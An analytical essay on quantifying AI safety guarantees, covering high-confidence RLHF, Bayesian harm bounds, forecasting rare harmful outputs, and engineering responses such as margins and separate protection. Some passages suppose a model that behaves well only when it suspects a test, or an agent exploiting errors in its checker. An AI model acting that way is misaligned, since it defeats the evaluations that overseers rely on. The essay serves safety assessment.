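Some AI methods state both the level of harm they allow and the probability δ that the guarantee is false. One is high-confidence RLHF, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developed for language models. A separate cost model, trained on people's judgements, scores how harmful each reply is. The developers choose a limit τ on the average cost and set aside some prompts for a final test. They train the language model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit. The model passes the final test only if

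$$\bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

where c̄ is the average cost of its replies to m test prompts, σ is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as δ shrinks. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found".

Chittepu and colleagues set δ at 10% and ran the method 30 times on a small model with 1,000 training examples. It never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, so the experiment only just supports the guarantee. In a single run on a larger model, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test prompts, the method met all five limits they tried, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

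The t-test does not work for rare catastrophes. Suppose the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is p. If 4,000 test replies contain no catastrophe, c̄ and σ are both zero, and the formula gives an upper bound of zero. The correct bound at the same δ of 10% is about 1 in 1,700. The t-test fails because it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is badly wrong for rare events. Chittepu and colleagues also describe Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this assumption but gives a much looser bound of 1.7% in this case.

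The guarantee also covers only one run. A developer who keeps training new candidates until one passes could have a 65% chance of approving an unsafe one within ten tries, if all ten candidates are unsafe and each has an independent 10% chance of passing by mistake.

### A bound from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking every action before an agent takes it. The check uses many theories of how the world works, each with a prior probability that is updated as data D arrive. Each theory i gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory, i*, without knowing which theory is true.

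The proof rests on how far the data can mislead the checker. If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's probability never rises on average. The chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior probability. Dividing by this minimum gives

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \le \max_i \frac{P(i \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

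A single δ covers every action the agent ever takes, so the chances of error do not add up over time. The bound's weak point is the prior on the true theory, P(i*), which is in the denominator. Suppose the data have made one theory almost certain, and this theory gives an action a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a blackout. Suppose also that no other theory has a larger product of probability and harm. With δ at 1%, the bound is as follows.

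| Prior probability of the true theory | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | above 100%, so no information |

Theories detailed enough to describe a power grid would be so numerous that most must have tiny priors. If the true theory is not on the list, its prior is zero and there is no bound.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a stronger version. The checker ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is more than a small fraction of the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. If this fraction is below δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept, and the highest harm probability among the kept theories is a valid bound. With this version, a low prior forces the checker to keep a great many implausible theories, and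 a single one that assigns a high probability to harm is enough to block an action.

One experiment tested this on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds and "dies" if a reward is too high. The game had 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start. The agent rarely died but could do almost nothing when the checker kept many theories, and it earned more but died often when the checker kept few. Even a checker that knew the true theory let many agents die when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 such risks compound to a 93% chance of death.

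The 2025 revision of the paper still lists open problems: calculating the probabilities efficiently, limiting excessive caution, and correcting errors in the neural networks that would have to estimate everything. An agent might also learn to exploit those errors. The method clarifies what a guarantee would require but does not yet provide one for any real system.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

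*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Anthropic researchers, describes a way around the 3/n limit. The team estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful reply, instead of only recording whether it does. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time testers try it and still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of answering.

They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. They found that −ln q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. If q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000, that factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 0.2% for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million. So even if a thousand queries all get harmless replies, they can be used to predict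 that a larger set will include a query that would often succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

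The method replaces missing trials with an assumption about the shape of the tail, and it comes with no δ. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but confirming that would require running them. They also assume that users in deployment send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but an attacker who adapts to the model will send different ones.

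### Tests that a model can recognise

Every method so far needs trials that resemble deployment, but an AI system may be able to tell a test from real use. Suppose a language model considers that it might be under evaluation in 96% of trials.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself show that it behaves better because of that suspicion. It may be equally suspicious, and equally careful, in real use. But if it behaves well only when it suspects a test, the trials in which it does so provide no evidence about deployment. If those make up 96% of trials, the bound rises from 3/n to 75/n, and the remaining 4% may be an unusual sample. If the model always recognises the test, even a billion good results provide no evidence about p in deployment. The same problem arises when people know that an inspector is watching, but engineers never faced it with aircraft software.

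### Acting without proof

A regulator who wants p below one in a million could add a safety margin and require one in 10 million. This helps if estimates tend to be wrong by a factor of up to ten. It doesn't protect against a flawed argument, and the stricter level is harder to demonstrate. Margins work well for bridges because a beam that can carry three times the expected load can also carry the expected load. As Littlewood and Strigini note, software usually has no comparable measure of stress, and it fails on particular combinations of events.

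Limits on observable precursors are more promising. Suppose the agent can destroy transformers only by issuing a dangerous command that a separate protective device fails to block. If the chance of such a command is at most 1 in 1,000 per year, and the device misses at most 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million per year. The owners could support these limits with 3,000 simulated years and 3,000 tests of the device, instead of three million simulated years. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 90%.

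The calculation fails if the agent can cause the damage by another route, or if it tends to issue the commands that the device misses. A simple device is easier to check for such gaps than the agent is. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* makes this a general rule for life-critical computers, stating that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Similarly, under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any stricter target needed separate protection. For AI, precursors may also appear in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

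Staged exposure, which means starting with one small network and expanding only after a good record, provides less evidence than people may expect. By the formula for an observer with no prior opinion, doubling the total experience carries a 50% chance of a failure along the way, and keeping that chance below 1% allows only about 1% more exposure at each stage. Going slowly is valuable mainly because an early failure harms one small area instead of a thousand regions. It does not help against a harm that would affect everyone the first time it happened.

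The remaining option is to refuse to proceed, which Littlewood and Strigini include among the honest options, along with openly accepting a looser requirement early in a system's life. They regard the looser requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by stretching the evidence. Refusal is easiest to defend when the present arrangement is tolerable and its risks are well known. For example, decades of records on human grid operators can support a bound of 1 in 1,000 per year far better than any evidence can support one in a million for a new agent. But demanding proof only for the new option can leave a worse one in place. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that where doing nothing is just one option among others, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because they have nothing better.

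### Whether an uncheckable level is still useful

Some experienced engineers told Littlewood and Strigini that numerical targets for design faults waste resources and tempt people to deceive themselves. The targets can certainly become stricter than the evidence can support. Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in 10 million demands. About 20 years later, the requirement for a proposed new reactor was at most one failure in a billion demands, although the ability to check such claims had not improved to match.

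Yet even when nobody can confirm that an agent meets a level, it may be easy to show that it doesn't. If an agent causes one simulated blackout in 1,000 years of trials, its p is almost certainly far above one in a million, and the owners know that they have to change the design. The level also affects the design before any testing. A well-tested agent might be enough by itself if ε is 1 in 100, but if ε is one in a million, the owners need separate protection, because no feasible test of the agent alone could support the claim that it meets that level. Touzet and colleagues want research on AI components that engineers can prove safe, so that preventing the worst harms does not depend on estimates.

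Measuring reliability can also reveal improvements that a checklist would miss. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may overlook risk reductions that ALARP would require. Ashmore also argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

An ε that can't be checked becomes dangerous when people treat it as something the evidence has shown. Littlewood and Strigini would attach a confidence level to every reliability claim. If ε is one in a million per year and the evidence supports only one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the owners should publish both figures, so that whoever approves the agent knows that the factor of 100 between them is based on judgement.
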